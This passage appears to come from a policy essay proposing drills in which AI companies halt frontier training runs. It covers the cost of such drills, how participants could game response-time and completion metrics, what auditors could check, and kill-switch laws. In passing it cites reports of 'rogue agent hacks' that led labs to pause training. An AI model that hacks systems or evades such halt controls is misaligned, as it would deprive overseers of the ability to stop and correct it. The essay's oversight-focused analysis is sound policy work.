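| Will the staff on duty interrupt valuable work? | No | No | Partly |
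| Would the company stay stopped for weeks? | No | No | No |

The fifth answer is only "partly" because staff would find it easier to stop a run if they knew they could restart it an hour later. Even so, a real stop could reveal that the engineer on duty lacks permission to end the run, or that the cluster's software restarts it automatically.

The cost is manageable for a large company. Take the earlier illustration of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Suppose that the run stays idle for an hour, takes another hour to restart and loses half an hour of work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. The drill costs

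2.5 × 100,000 × $2 = $500,000.

The same drill on a replica with 1,000 chips would cost $5,000, plus the cost of building the replica. Four real stops a year would take ten hours. Companies can evidently survive interruptions much longer than a drill. OpenAI's pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, or 264 hours, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It covered training, evaluations and tool use for the company's most capable models, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) later reported that training had restarted. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning.

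Damage to the training run is the greater danger. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led exercises in attacking AI companies' systems, advises organisers to use isolated clusters and replica training pipelines instead of production systems. It also warns that having to restart a frontier run could be financially catastrophic. An orderly stop with a fresh checkpoint is much less risky than an attempt to corrupt a model, so this advice applies less strongly to halt exercises, but it is still a good reason to begin with replicas.

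A sensible programme would rehearse decisions through discussion, practise the commands on replicas every few months, and stop one real run at each company about once a year. The auditor would choose the moment within an agreed month, and the company could refuse once for a stated technical reason. Large runs sometimes stop anyway for maintenance or hardware faults, and organisers could use some of these stops to check the restart at almost no extra cost. That would not test the company's ability to stop a run on request, because the stop would have been planned by the company or caused by a fault.

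Every participating company should face the same number of real stops. Companies could fairly object if only some of them had to take part. Losing a few hours matters little, but no company would want to risk its best run if a competitor didn't have to.

### How the rules could become routine

Some participants will learn to satisfy these rules without becoming better prepared. Response times are the easiest to game. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September the alert took about 12 minutes and the acknowledgement three more, both good times, but the run continued for hours. Nobody was gaming the times in that case, but a contact point could get equally good ones with an automatic reply. The clock should run until the training has stopped. In communication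 drills, some messages could include a question that only an official with authority can answer.

It is almost as easy to inflate the completion rates by adding trivial recommendations. Suppose the organisers of the invented exercise add 20 to their register, such as updating a contact list, and all 20 get done and pass a retest. The reported rate rises from 75 to 83 percent and the verified rate from 22.5 to 48 percent (29 out of 60), though nobody has corrected any more of the original faults. The register should therefore give separate rates for serious and minor faults, and somebody other than the owners should decide which are serious.

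An outside auditor could look for several kinds of gaming:

| How participants might game the rule | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Sending someone with an impressive title and no power | Whether that person's account can really end a training run |
| Spending five minutes on a required decision | Recordings, and whether the discussion ended in a decision |
| Warning each other about an unannounced drill | Whether offices called late in a round answer faster than those called first |
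| Reporting a stop too early | The data centre's electricity use |
| Writing only easy recommendations | Observers' notes, compared with the final report |
| Shrinking an exercise to meet its date | Hours, roles and decisions, compared with earlier years |

The auditor could also plant harmless faults in the exercise. An audit can establish that a government official had the power to order a halt, but not that the official would use it against a national champion in an AI race. Auditors also get used to the people they inspect, especially if those people pay them. The programme could pay auditors from a common fund and replace them every few years.

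California may soon test this. In September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked officials for recommendations on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that it works. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for such organisations. Ongoing verification would be more useful for exercises than the audit in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which follows a real shutdown order and so could not find a broken switch beforehand. But ongoing verification could easily become an annual visit on a date that everyone knows.

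### What a voluntary group could adopt now

A few companies and governments could adopt most of these rules without a treaty. The UN's cyber directory is a precedent, because states created it by consensus in a working group, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026).

| Rule | Voluntary group | What would need law or a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Required roles | Companies can fill theirs | Giving an official the power to order a halt |
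| Independent scenarios | Can start now | Making reluctant states attend |
| Unannounced drills | Can start now | Nothing |
| Separate sessions | Can start now | Nothing |
| Public summary | Can start now | Overriding national secrecy rules |
| Register | Can start now | Compelling a retest in another country |
| Fixed schedule | Can start now | Penalties for missed exercises |
| Brief real stops | Each company can stop its own runs | Inspecting foreign data centres and imposing equal burdens |

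National law could cover part of the last column. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, and a similar law could require drills. But an American law would not oblige a Chinese company to let inspectors watch it carry out a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global "pause button" that combines technical controls, chip tracing and legal authority over large training runs. Governments would have to grant that authority by agreement before an exercise could test it.

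Companies acting together also face a legal risk. TechSpot reports that calls by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to slow development have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Stopping for an hour in a drill is very different from agreeing to produce less, but company lawyers may want a government to organise any drill in which competitors stop at the same time. Communication drills and stops at a single company raise fewer legal difficulties, so a voluntary group could begin with those.

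The programme's weakness would be that members could leave after a bad result. The founding agreement could require a public notice, on the day a member withdraws, that lists the exercises it attended and how many of its serious faults remain unresolved. Some companies would refuse to join on those terms, and it would be useful to know which ones before an emergency.
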